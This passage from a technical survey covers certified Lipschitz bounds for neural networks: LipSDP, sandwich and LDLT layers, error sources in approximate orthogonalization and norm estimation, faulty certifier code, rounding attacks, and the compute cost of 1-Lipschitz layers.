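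Separate multipliers also correct for units with different scales. The function (σ(10x₁)/10, σ(x₂)) is 1-Lipschitz, but its weight matrices have norms 10 and 1, so the product bound is 10. LipSDP gives a bound of 5.05 with a single multiplier for both units, and 1 with λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 1.

With ReLU, rescaling the hidden units achieves part of this gain without a semidefinite program. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged but can lower the product bound. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small network trained on MNIST. The best rescaling lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite method called ECLipsE gave a bound of 17.88 in almost five minutes, so rescaling achieved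 just over half of the improvement.

Deeper networks add one block row per hidden layer. With two hidden layers and weights W₁, W₂ and W₃, the rows are

(ρI, −W₁ᵀΛ₁, 0), (−Λ₁W₁, 2Λ₁, −W₂ᵀΛ₂) and (0, −Λ₂W₂, 2Λ₂ − W₃ᵀW₃).

### What the inequality ignores

The biases do not appear in the matrix, so the LipSDP bound must hold for every choice of biases. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is zero everywhere, but its LipSDP bound is 1, because the same weights with another bias give ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has slope 1 between 0 and 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that this looseness can grow in proportion to layer width.

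Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a tighter version with extra multipliers for pairs of units, on the grounds that all units use the same activation. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, explain why this version is wrong. If the inputs of two units change by the same amount, the extra constraint forces their outputs to change equally, which fails when one ReLU unit is active and the other is not. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the faulty version would certify every positive constant as a Lipschitz bound, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The version with one multiplier per unit is sound.

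### The cost of solving it

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) show in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that the problem stays hard even for convex ReLU networks with one hidden layer. LipSDP runs in polynomial time, but its running time grows quickly with layer size. In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues, it took 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. By comparison, a single 32×32 feature map with 64 channels has 65,536 units.

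Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network of 50,000 units in 500 layers, also in about 12 minutes, by cutting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, instead split the large constraint into smaller ones that are jointly equivalent to it, which helps most in deep networks. Syed and Hu don't use a solver. They choose the multipliers one layer at a time from formulas, including the absolute row sums that AOL uses, but their bound is looser.

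All of these methods bound the Lipschitz constant of a network that is already trained. Imposing LipSDP during training is harder, because the condition contains products of the unknown weights and multipliers, and the set of allowed weights is not convex. Treating ΛW as the variable makes the problem convex, but each training step then needs a projection onto the allowed set or a barrier term to keep the weights inside it. Wang and Manchester report that these steps become a bottleneck at around 1,000 units.

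### The sandwich layer

Wang and Manchester remove the constraint by constructing weights that always satisfy it. A matrix of the form PPᵀ never has a negative eigenvalue, so they choose P and compute the weights from PPᵀ. PPᵀ must have the same block structure as the LipSDP matrix, which has non-zero blocks only on the diagonal and directly beside it. It has this structure when P has non-zero blocks only on the diagonal and directly below it.

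The diagonal block of each hidden layer must also be a diagonal matrix, because it holds the multipliers. Let Ψ be a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and let the layer's row of P contain the blocks −ΨB and ΨA. Its diagonal block in PPᵀ is then

Ψ(AAᵀ + BBᵀ)Ψ,

which equals Ψ² if AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. The Cayley transform for tall matrices produces such a pair. It turns unconstrained matrices X and Y into a matrix with orthonormal columns, whose top part is Aᵀ and whose bottom part is Bᵀ. The entries of Ψ are exponentials of free parameters, so they are always positive.

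The weight matrix between hidden layers k − 1 and k comes out as

W_k = 2Ψ_k⁻¹B_k · A_{k−1}ᵀΨ_{k−1}.

Each weight matrix thus depends on the parameters of two neighbouring layers. Splitting it at the dot and giving each part a factor of √2 separates the parameters again. This gives the sandwich layer,

h(x) = √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

A short calculation confirms that the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With d, v and u as before, v = √2·Ψ⁻¹Bd. Let w = BᵀΨu. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the squared change in the output is

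2‖AᵀΨu‖² = 2‖Ψu‖² − 2‖w‖².

Slope restriction with the multipliers Ψ² gives ‖Ψu‖² ≤ uᵀΨ²v = √2·wᵀd. The squared change is therefore at most

2√2·wᵀd − 2‖w‖² = ‖d‖² − ‖d − √2·w‖² ≤ ‖d‖².

To get a bound γ other than 1, Wang and Manchester multiply the network's input and output by √γ each.

A single sandwich layer with ReLU can compute the absolute value. If Ψ = I, b = 0, B is the column (1, −1)/√2, and A has columns (1, 1)/√2 and (0, 0), then AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I and the layer outputs (|x|, 0). The layer is 1-Lipschitz, although its input and output weights each have norm √2 and no rescaling of the two units brings the product of these norms below 2. On bounded inputs, a third unit with a large bias stays active and can pass another channel through unchanged, so sandwich layers with ReLU can also reproduce MaxMin. The theorem that norm-bounded ReLU networks lose gradient norm unless they are linear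 does not apply to sandwich layers.

Wang and Manchester describe Ψ as letting training adjust the shape of each activation, which is true for tanh. For ReLU, ψ·σ(v/ψ + b) equals σ(v + ψb), so Ψ only rescales the bias, much like the trainable weights q in SLL.

### Which networks it covers

Wang and Manchester proved that a feedforward network without skip connections satisfies LipSDP with positive multipliers for a given bound γ exactly when its weights have the form above. The parameterization therefore covers every such network whose weight norms have a product of at most γ, as well as some whose product is larger, such as the network for |x|.

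The sandwich parameterization doesn't cover every network that is truly γ-Lipschitz. For example, 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x) is zero, but LipSDP gives it a bound of 2, so no 1-Lipschitz sandwich network has those weights. The theorem also doesn't apply to MaxMin activations, because MaxMin is not slope-restricted.

Araujo and colleagues gave a matrix condition for layers of the form Hx + Gσ(Wᵀx + b). Sandwich layers have H = 0, and SLL has H = I. If σ is the identity, the sandwich layer is linear with matrix 2AᵀB, and Wang and Manchester proved that every matrix of norm at most 1 can be written this way.

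For convolutions, Wang and Manchester apply the Cayley transform in the Fourier domain. Because the activation σ acts on pixels, the layer needs an inverse Fourier transform before σ and a forward one after it. The layer inverts as many complex matrices as a Cayley layer and uses circular padding. Boissin and colleagues propose building the pair A and B from an explicit AOC kernel instead, mainly for large images, but their version was still under development in 2025.

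### Equilibrium networks and state-space convolutions

The idea of parameterizing the LipSDP condition came from control theory, where engineers had long used slope restriction to prove that feedback systems with a nonlinear part are stable. *Synthesis of Data-Driven Nonlinear State Observers using Lipschitz-Bounded Neural Networks* (2023) uses sandwich networks to estimate a system's hidden state from measurements and relates the approach to controller parameterization.

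Revay, Wang and Manchester gave the first direct parameterization in 2020, for equilibrium networks. The hidden vector z of such a network solves the equation

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),

so every unit can depend on every other. A feedforward network is the special case in which W has blocks only directly below its diagonal. With output Yz, LipSDP for a bound γ requires that

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (ΛUUᵀΛ + YᵀY)/γ

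has no negative eigenvalue. A full matrix W makes this easy. One can choose Λ, U, Y and a further matrix N freely, set the expression equal to NᵀN, and solve for W. The solution leaves a skew-symmetric matrix free as well. In a deep feedforward network, most blocks of W must be zero, so this solution is not available, and the block structure of P takes its place. The price of an equilibrium network is that it has to solve an equation for every input. Revay and colleagues later extended the method to recurrent equilibrium networks, which also carry a state from one time step to the next.

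Pauli and colleagues applied the approach to convolutions by writing them in state-space form, as a filter with a memory. With a two-weight kernel (a, b), the output is y = a·x + b·s, where s is the previous input. Suppose there is a number p ≥ 0 such that, at every step,

x² − y² ≥ p·x² − p·s².

The right-hand side is the increase in p·s², a kind of stored energy, because x becomes the next s. When we sum the inequality over all steps, the stored terms cancel except the first and last. The first is zero and the last is at least zero, so the sum of the squared outputs is at most the sum of the squared inputs. For the kernel (1/2, 1/2), p = 1/2 works because the left side minus the right side is (x − s)²/4, which is never negative.

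Control engineers call a system with this property dissipative. Longer kernels need a longer memory, and p becomes a matrix whose size depends on the kernel and the number of channels but not on the signal's length. The proof doesn't require a Fourier transform or circular padding. For one-dimensional convolutions, Pauli and colleagues (2023) built the weights from the Cayley transform and the controllability Gramian, a matrix that describes how strongly inputs can drive the memory.

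*LipKernel* (2024) extends the method to images with a two-dimensional state-space model, the Roesser model, which has one memory running along the rows and another along the columns. LipKernel parameterizes the kernel directly, so the trained layer is an ordinary convolution. Each layer satisfies a matrix inequality, and together these inequalities bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The framework also works with any other dissipative layer.

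### Residual blocks with several inner layers

SLL has a single activation inside each residual block, whereas blocks in ordinary ResNets have more. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, treat blocks of the form

x ↦ Ax + Bσ(C_n ⋯ σ(C₁x + b₁) ⋯ + b_n).

The skip connection adds blocks in the corners of the LipSDP matrix, so it no longer has the narrow shape that Wang and Manchester use. Juston and colleagues factor it as LDLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with identity matrices on its diagonal and D is block-diagonal. The matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when no block of D has one, and each block depends only on weights earlier in the sequence. The layer can therefore build its weights in order. Each C_j is a free matrix W_j, rescaled as

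C_j = √2·W_j(αI + W_jᵀW_j)^(−1/2)·D_j^(1/2), with α > 0,

and B receives whatever room is left.

With a plain skip connection (A = I) and a bound of 1, the matrix inequality requires the blocks beside the top-left one to be zero, as in the condition for a single layer. With one inner layer, B and C₁ share a block and can cancel, which is how SLL works. With two or more, they are in separate blocks, so both must be zero and a plain skip connection can't be used. The inequality is stricter than necessary here, since x − 2·ReLU(ReLU(x)) has this form and equals −|x|, which is 1-Lipschitz. The LDLT layer instead makes A trainable and always keeps its norm below the bound.

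Juston and colleagues claim that their weights cover the whole LipSDP set except for degenerate cases, but their construction fixes every multiplier at 1. This loses no functions for ReLU, because rescaling the hidden units can turn any positive multipliers into ones, but it does lose functions for tanh. For example, LipSDP certifies tanh(10x)/10 as 1-Lipschitz with λ = 0.01, but with λ = 1 and no skip connection, the inner weight of 10 would have to be at most √2.

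They report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 data sets from the UCI collection. These are small tables rather than images, so the result gives little evidence about convolutional networks.

### Whether a tighter bound improves the network

Wang and Manchester trained networks with eight hidden layers to fit a square wave, which pushes the slope as high as the parameterization allows. They then searched for the steepest slope and divided it by the certified bound.

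| Certified bound | AOL | Orthogonal | SLL | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2% | 74.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 72.8% | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 47.9% | 64.5% | 67.9% | 94.0% |

In the sandwich network with Lipschitz bound 1, the product of the weight matrices' norms was 65.9. Part of that product may come only from the scaling by Ψ, which for ReLU changes the weight matrices but not the function the network computes.

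On images, they measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at radius 36/255. The table shows their largest models on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and their medium models on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes).

| Data set | Layer | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AOL | 48M | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Orthogonal | 48M | 52.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 118M | 54.8% | 44.0% |
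| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich | 48M | 57.5% | 48.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AOL | 43M | 16.8% | 14.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Orthogonal | 43M | 30.9% | 26.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL | 314M | 30.3% | 24.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Sandwich | 37M | 35.0% | 29.9% |

The sandwich layer clearly performs best, but these experiments used ReLU as the default activation. Orthogonal and AOL layers do better with MaxMin, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of constraining the layers jointly. On CIFAR-10, however, a much larger SLL network did slightly better.

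The certified results are closer. On CIFAR-100, a sandwich network with 26 million parameters certified 35.3% of test images at 36/255, compared with 34.7% for an SLL network with 41 million and 36.5% for one with 236 million. On Tiny-ImageNet, a sandwich network with 39 million parameters reached 24.7%, compared with 23.0% for the largest SLL network, which has 1.1 billion. Wang and Manchester took the SLL figures from the first version of the SLL paper, which Araujo and colleagues later corrected for the error in their code, so differences of a point or two mean little.

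LipSDP improves on the product bound by using the fact that the activation never decreases, so the benefit should be smaller with activations that can decrease. For activations with slopes between −1 and 1, such as the absolute value, the terms that link neighbouring layers drop out of the inequality of Fazlyab and colleagues, leaving the product bound with the best rescaling of the units. LipSDP cannot improve the bound for a network of square orthogonal layers and absolute values, because the product bound is already exact.

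Kuang and colleagues take this further by designing the activation around the product bound. It replaces each value x with the pair (cos x, sin x). The derivative of the pair, (−sin x, cos x), always has length 1, so the activation preserves the size of small changes. The network doesn't need biases, because sin(x + b) is a weighted sum of sin x and cos x, so the weights can absorb the shift. Each unit has a trainable scale for rescaling. They enforce the limit on the product of norms as a constraint during training, rather than through a parameterization.

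With this combination, they report lower cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) than sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL networks at most of the Lipschitz bounds they tested. They also trained autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, constraining the network not to expand distances in a learned norm. Their own had the lowest reconstruction error at every compression level, 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the standard linear method.

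A looser bounding method does not have to give a worse network if training and the choice of activation keep the bound close to the true constant. However, the comparison changes the activation, the bound and the training method together, so it does not show that the product bound would match LipSDP for ReLU networks. Lower cross-entropy also does not guarantee higher certified accuracy.

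## Whether certificates hold when orthogonality is approximate

A certificate remains valid if the bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant is too large, but not if it is too small. Many of the layers above satisfy their constraint only approximately because they stop an iteration early, truncate a series or round numbers. For these layers, the direction of the error matters as well as its size.

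### Stopping the Björck iteration early

BCOP orthogonalizes its matrices with the Björck iteration, which repeats the step

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The step leaves the singular vectors alone and changes each singular value separately. With the usual β = 1/2, it sends s to s(3 − s²)/2, as the iteration in LOT does. Because

1 − s(3 − s²)/2 = (1 − s)²(2 + s)/2,

no step can produce a value above 1, and any start between 0 and √3 stays between 0 and 1 afterwards. In exact arithmetic, stopping early is therefore as safe here as it is in LOT.

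Boissin and colleagues first divide W by an estimate of its largest singular value. If the estimate is slightly low, the largest singular value of the result is slightly above 1. This does no harm with β = 1/2, because a singular value of 1.05 becomes 0.996 after one step. With β = 1/4, it becomes 1.023 and approaches 1 from above, so stopping early would leave a layer that stretches some inputs.

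Boissin and colleagues say that 12 to 25 iterations are enough in practice. The smallest singular values take longest to reach 1. A singular value that starts at 0.001 is still about 0.13 after 12 iterations but almost exactly 1 after 20.

In BCOP, the error carries over into the projections. If R has singular values s between 0 and 1, then P = RRᵀ has eigenvalues p = s², also between 0 and 1, and the frequency matrix P + e^{iθ}(I − P) has eigenvalues p + e^{iθ}(1 − p). Each is a weighted average of two points on the unit circle, so its absolute value is at most 1. The merged kernel is therefore still 1-Lipschitz. Singla and Feizi criticize BCOP for not bounding its approximation error, but this error reduces the gradient norm without invalidating the certificates.

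### Cutting off the exponential

A truncated exponential can err either way. On an eigenvector of a skew-symmetric matrix with eigenvalue iθ, the first three terms of the series multiply the length by |1 + iθ − θ²/2|. The square of this gain is

(1 − θ²/2)² + θ² = 1 + θ⁴/4,

so three terms stretch every direction that they turn at all. The table shows what further terms do.

| Terms | Squared gain | Gain at θ = 1 | Gain at θ = 2 | 20 layers at θ = 1 |
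|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 + θ⁴/4 | 1.118 | 2.236 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 1 − θ⁴/12 + θ⁶/36 | 0.972 | 1.202 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1 − θ⁶/72 + θ⁸/576 | 0.994 | 0.745 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 1 + θ⁶/360 − θ⁸/960 + θ¹⁰/14400 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.02 |

Truncating the exponential series to four terms does not increase the norm for θ up to √3, but does beyond that. With five terms, the limit is √8. SOC uses 12 terms at evaluation, which keeps any increase negligible.

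Boissin and colleagues shorten the series to 3 to 4 iterations, with angles of at most 1 radian. Whether the shortened series can stretch a vector depends on what counts as an iteration. In their algorithm for dense layers, each iteration adds one power after the identity, so three iterations give four terms, which can only shrink a vector. If the count included the identity, three iterations would give only three terms and could stretch a vector by 12% per layer.

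Hu and colleagues also truncate the exponential, but they do so when they update an orthogonal matrix during training. They use three terms when the update's Frobenius norm is below 0.05. Its eigenvalues come in pairs ±iθ, so θ is at most 0.035, and one update stretches a vector by at most two parts in ten million. A thousand such updates could stretch it by up to 0.02%. At the end of each epoch, they use a singular value decomposition to reset all singular values to 1.

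### Small excesses over many layers

If each of 20 layers has a norm of up to 1.001, the network's constant can reach 1.02. With 1.005 per layer it can reach 1.10, and with 1.01, 1.22. The remedy is to bound the norm Lᵢ of each layer and divide by the product:

radius = M(x) / (√2 · L₁L₂⋯Lₙ).

If each of 20 layers has a spectral norm of 1.005, the certified radius of the cat image from the first section falls from 0.354 to 0.320. The image stays certified at 72/255 as long as each layer's norm exceeds 1 by at most about 1.1%.

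### Power iteration errs from below

Spectral normalization and CPL usually estimate ‖W‖ by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a random vector v by WᵀW, which turns v towards the direction that W stretches most, and takes ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ as the estimate. W stretches no vector by more than ‖W‖, so the estimate is never too high. If it is too low, dividing W by it leaves a norm above 1, and the certified radii are too large.

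Power iteration can take many steps to detect a single bad direction in an almost orthogonal layer. Suppose that one of a layer's 65,536 singular values is 1.1 and the others are all 1. A random starting vector v has about 1/65,536 of its squared length in the bad direction, and each step raises that part by a factor of 1.46 relative to the rest. The estimate of the largest singular value is about 1.003 after 20 steps, 1.06 after 30 and 1.10 after 50, so stopping after 20 steps would make the layer look almost exactly 1-Lipschitz. Boissin and colleagues reuse v from one weight update to the next, which helps because the weights change slowly.

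CPL magnifies errors in the spectral norm estimate. With the exact norm, a CPL layer multiplies the top singular direction by 1 − 2 = −1. If the estimate is 1% too low, the factor becomes 1 − 2/0.99² = −1.041, and 20 such layers could stretch a perturbation by a factor of 2.2.

### Gram iteration errs from above

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, start from G₁ = W and repeatedly multiply the matrix by its own conjugate transpose, G_{t+1} = G_t*G_t. Each step squares the singular values. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is at least its largest singular value, so undoing the squaring with a root gives an upper bound at every step:

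‖W‖ ≤ ‖G_t‖_F^(2^(1−t)) = (Σᵢ σᵢ^(2^t))^(1/2^t).

For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.95, the bound falls from 1.38 to 1.16, 1.07, 1.02, 1.006 and 1.0006 over successive steps. The code rescales the matrix at each step to prevent overflow, and must undo the rescaling at the end for the result to be a valid bound. For a circular convolution, the method handles all the frequency matrices in parallel and takes the largest result.

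On 100 random 2000×1000 matrices, Gram iteration always converged in under 15 steps. Power iteration needed more than 2,000 steps, and sometimes 5,000, and its estimates stayed below the true norm throughout.

Gram iteration converges slowly on orthogonal layers. If all 64 singular values of a frequency matrix equal 1, the bound is 64^(1/2^t), and each step only halves the excess. The much faster convergence that Delattre and colleagues claim for every matrix does not occur when the largest singular value repeats. After six iterations, the bound is 3.3% too high, which over 20 layers would cut the certified radii almost in half. After 12 iterations, the same 20 layers would cut them by about 1%.

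### The "Fantastic Four" bound

SOC keeps its series short by using a bound computed from the reshaped kernel, nicknamed "Fantastic Four". In theory this is an upper bound on the convolution's spectral norm, but the usual code computes the bound's four spectral norms by power iteration, which can underestimate them, so the result may not be an upper bound. For one convolution of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Delattre and colleagues obtained 2.03 with this method, below their reference value of 2.05, which is itself a power iteration estimate and may be too low.

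For SOC this hardly matters. If ‖J‖ is 1% larger than intended, the 12-term truncation bound rises only from 0.000015 to 0.000017.

The Fantastic Four bound is usually much too high, and the error compounds across layers. For the whole ResNet-18, it was 88 times the reference, while Gram iteration gave 1.47 times the reference. For VGG16, which has no skip connections, the Fantastic Four bound was 24 times the reference and Gram iteration gave 1.14 times.

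### Bounds for the wrong padding

Gram iteration in the Fourier domain bounds the norm of the circular convolution, but most networks pad with zeros. The zero-padded layer can have the larger norm. The kernel (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) is orthogonal on a ring of three positions. With zero padding, its matrix has the rows

(−1/3, 2/3, 0), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (0, 2/3, −1/3),

and its largest singular value is 1.28. A ring of three positions samples only three frequencies, and this kernel has larger gains in between. A small kernel that is orthogonal on every image size has no such peaks, so the problem concerns kernels about as wide as the image and layers that bound their norm without being orthogonal.

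Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, multiply the circular bound by a correction factor,

(1/(1 − α))^(2^(−t)),

where α depends on the kernel width k, the number n of sampled frequencies per direction and the step t. They state α = 2^t·⌊k/2⌋/n, but the sampling theorem they rely on gives twice that. A counterexample to their formula is the 3×3 kernel formed by multiplying (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) with itself. Its gain is 1 at all frequencies of a 3×3 image, so their formula with t = 1 limits its norm on larger images to √3 ≈ 1.73. On a 4×4 image it enlarges a checkerboard pattern by 25/9 ≈ 2.78. For a 3×3 kernel with n = 224 and t = 5, the correction rises from 0.5% to 1.1% per layer.

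Their other method works without frequencies by convolving the kernel with itself, as AOL does to get its row sums, and repeating this on the result. It then sums absolute values and takes the root. The bound holds after every step for zero padding, but three steps enlarge a 3×3 kernel to 17×17.

Delattre and colleagues also use these iterated sums to rescale the weights in SLL layers, much like the multi-step AOL in Orthogonium. With three steps, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs.

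Zero padding does not weaken SOC's certificate, because the kernel's matrix is still skew-symmetric with zero padding. Boissin and colleagues, however, consider it hard to determine how zero padding affects SOC's Lipschitz constant.

### Faults in code

A certificate can be wrong even when its theorem is correct, because the code may omit a factor. Boissin and colleagues tested the original code for the Householder activation by computing its Jacobian on small random inputs, and found that a missing factor of 1/√2 made the activation √2-Lipschitz. For 20 such activations, the product bound is 1,024 instead of 1. After the correction, the Jacobian's singular values were within 0.00001 of 1.

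Constants that prevent division by zero are another source of error, as in the first SLL code. Orthogonium's Cholesky method also adds one, factoring WWᵀ + εI instead of WWᵀ, but this error is safe because it turns a singular value s into s/√(s² + ε), which is below 1.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found a harmful constant in Leino and colleagues' published code for globally robust networks. The code certifies predictions using a bound on the Lipschitz constant, and its power iteration divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹. If the weights are tiny, the 10⁻⁹ dominates the length, and the computed norm is too low.

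To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary, non-robust MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. With ReLU this leaves the function unchanged, but it eventually drove the computed Lipschitz constants close to zero. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, wrongly presenting that share of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and provably robust. Tobler and colleagues showed that the certificates were false for 8,682 of the certified images, about 87% of the test set, by finding adversarial examples within that radius.

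Tobler and colleagues also found a fault in how the code handles ties. When all class scores are equal, the margin is zero, so the radius should be zero too. But the code excluded every score equal to the highest from the comparison, which left nothing to compare against, and it certified the input at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces equal scores, and they succeeded in doing so on networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

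### Rounding errors

Even correct code works with rounded numbers, and Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that an attacker can exploit this. Their attack moves the input by the certified radius towards the decision boundary, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values until one changes the class. Under their weaker criterion for success, the perturbation's length, as ordinary software computes it, must not exceed the radius. Under the stricter one, a guaranteed upper bound on that length must not exceed the radius.

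On random linear classifiers, where the certified radius is in theory the exact distance to the decision boundary, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time under the weaker criterion and 5% under the stricter one. On linear classifiers for MNIST digits, its highest success rates were 23% and 0.16%. Against an ordinary ReLU network with an optimization-based verifier, it succeeded on 1,531 of 9,671 images under the weaker criterion.

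These attacks need a certified radius that reaches almost exactly to the decision boundary. The radius of a 1-Lipschitz network usually stops well short of it, which leaves a margin for rounding errors but doesn't prove that the errors stay within it. The attacker must also be able to submit inputs with many decimal places, which an image file with 256 levels per colour does not allow.

Subtracting a small constant from the radius does not guarantee a valid certificate, because rounding errors grow with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier with inputs in the billions whose computed radius was off by up to about 1,000. They recommend computing the radius with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The lower limit of the radius is then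 used as the certified radius. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

For a 1-Lipschitz network, rounding in the forward pass has to enter the certificate too. Suppose each computed score differs from its exact value by at most η, at every input. Then the computed margin at x is at most 2η above the exact one, and the computed lead at the perturbed input can be another 2η below its exact value. With a computed margin M̃, the valid radius is

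(M̃(x) − 4η) / (√2 · L₁L₂⋯Lₙ).

In 32-bit arithmetic, one rounding changes a number by at most six parts in a hundred million, so η is usually negligible compared with margins of 0.2 or more. The 16-bit format bfloat16, in which Hu and colleagues train their networks, has a relative rounding error of up to 0.4%. Between 2 and 4, its numbers are 1/64 apart, so rounding can change the cat's score of 2.1 by up to 1/128. With η = 1/128, the cat image's radius falls from 0.354 to 0.331, before counting errors in earlier layers.

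Rounding the entries of an orthogonal 64×64 matrix to bfloat16 can also raise its spectral norm from 1 to at most 1.031, because the matrix has Frobenius norm 8 and each entry changes by at most 0.4%. The combined norm of twenty such layers could in the worst case reach 1.85, though rounding errors rarely line up this way. A certificate depends only on the final weights and the arithmetic at evaluation, so training in low precision does not by itself invalidate it. A network can train in 16 bits and compute its final weights and scores in 32 or 64, much as Xu and colleagues do for LOT's final matrices.

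### A verified certifier and sufficient checks

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The specification is that if the program certifies a score vector at radius ε, no input within ε of the original can get a different class. The program uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers.

The Dafny program bounds each layer's norm by Gram iteration. Because exact fractions would quickly become long, it cuts off matrix entries after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the norm of the discarded part. It computes square roots by repeatedly replacing r with (r + x/r)/2, which approaches √x from above. For x = 2, starting at r = 2, this gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216. The proof assumes a few mathematical facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as axioms.

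The guarantee reduces certified accuracy only slightly. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified code. On a dense CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy at radius 0.141 was 35.95%, 0.22 points lower than with the unverified code. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the first network and 19 hours for the second, but this is done only once per network. Each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds to certify.

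The program handles only dense ReLU networks without biases, so it does not yet cover any of the convolutional layers described here. Its specification also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, so the proof does not cover rounding in the forward pass.

Boissin and colleagues test convolutional layers most thoroughly. They build the layer's full matrix on an 8×8 image, with the actual padding and stride, and compute all its singular values. A small image makes border errors visible because the kernel covers much of it. They use this exact result to check faster methods that work on large images. They accept singular values that deviate from 1 by 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the layer. Over 20 layers, the network's Lipschitz constant L can exceed 1 by 0.2% at the first tolerance and by 10% at the second, so a layer that passes at 0.005 does not justify setting L to 1.

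A sound certificate for a trained network needs an upper bound on every layer's norm, computed from the stored weights and for the padding in use. The product of these bounds goes in the denominator of the certified radius. The certificate also needs a Jacobian test or a proof that bounds each activation's Lipschitz constant, and an allowance for rounding in the scores. Attacks and random test inputs cannot replace these steps, since they only give lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, but they are still useful because a single adversarial example inside a certified radius proves that the certificate is invalid.

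## Training time, inference time and memory

A 1-Lipschitz layer has to turn its trainable parameters into weights that satisfy the constraint, and apply those weights to the images. Applying the weights takes more computation as the batch size (the number of images processed at once) grows, but producing them takes the same amount for any batch size because every image in the batch shares them.

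During training, the layer recomputes its weights from its parameters for every batch. After training, the network can compute the final weights once and store them, so inference only requires processing the images.

### Counting operations

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, counted the two kinds of work separately for seven layers, in multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication followed by one addition). For a batch of b images of size s×s, with c channels in and out and a k×k kernel, an ordinary convolution takes C = bs²c²k² operations. Training stores M = bs²c numbers for its output and P = c²k² for its weights.

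| Layer | Operations on images | Operations on weights | Memory for images | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | C | none | M | P |
| AOL | C | c³k⁴ | M | 5P |
| BCOP | C | c³kt + c³k³ | M | c²kt + c²k³ |
| Cayley | bs²c² | s²c³ | 2.5M | 1.5s²c² |
| CPL | 2C | s²c²k² | 3M | P + s²c |
| LOT | bs²c² | 4s²c³t | 3M | 4s²c²t |
| SLL | 2C | c³k⁴ | 3M | 5P |
| SOC | tC | c²k²t | tM | P |

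Here t is the number of iterations. For SOC, t is the number of convolutions in the first and third columns of formulas and the number of power iteration steps in the second. The table gives only the leading terms for the forward pass. Backpropagation multiplies the number of operations by a constant factor.

The weight terms follow from how each layer is constructed. AOL and SLL correlate c² pairs of input channels, summing over c output channels and k⁴ pairs of window positions. BCOP orthogonalizes 2k − 1 matrices iteratively, and each iteration multiplies c×c matrices, which takes about c³ operations. CPL's power iteration is equivalent to convolving one extra image, which adds little computation to a batch of 256.

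Cayley and LOT process a c×c matrix at every frequency, which takes on the order of s²c³ operations. Cayley needs more operations for its weights than for its images once there are more channels than images in the batch. With ten iterations, LOT reaches this point when c exceeds b/40, or about six channels for a batch of 256. Networks usually double the channels when they halve the image side. This leaves the image term, bs²c², unchanged but doubles the weight term, s²c³, so the later layers take most of the time.

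Take one layer with s = 32, c = 256, k = 3 and b = 256, with 20 iterations for BCOP, ten for LOT and five convolutions for SOC. The formulas give these totals, in billions of operations and in gigabytes of 32-bit numbers:

| Layer | Images | Weights | Total | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 17 | 17 | 34 | 1.07 GB |
| Ordinary convolution | 155 | 0 | 155 | 0.27 GB |
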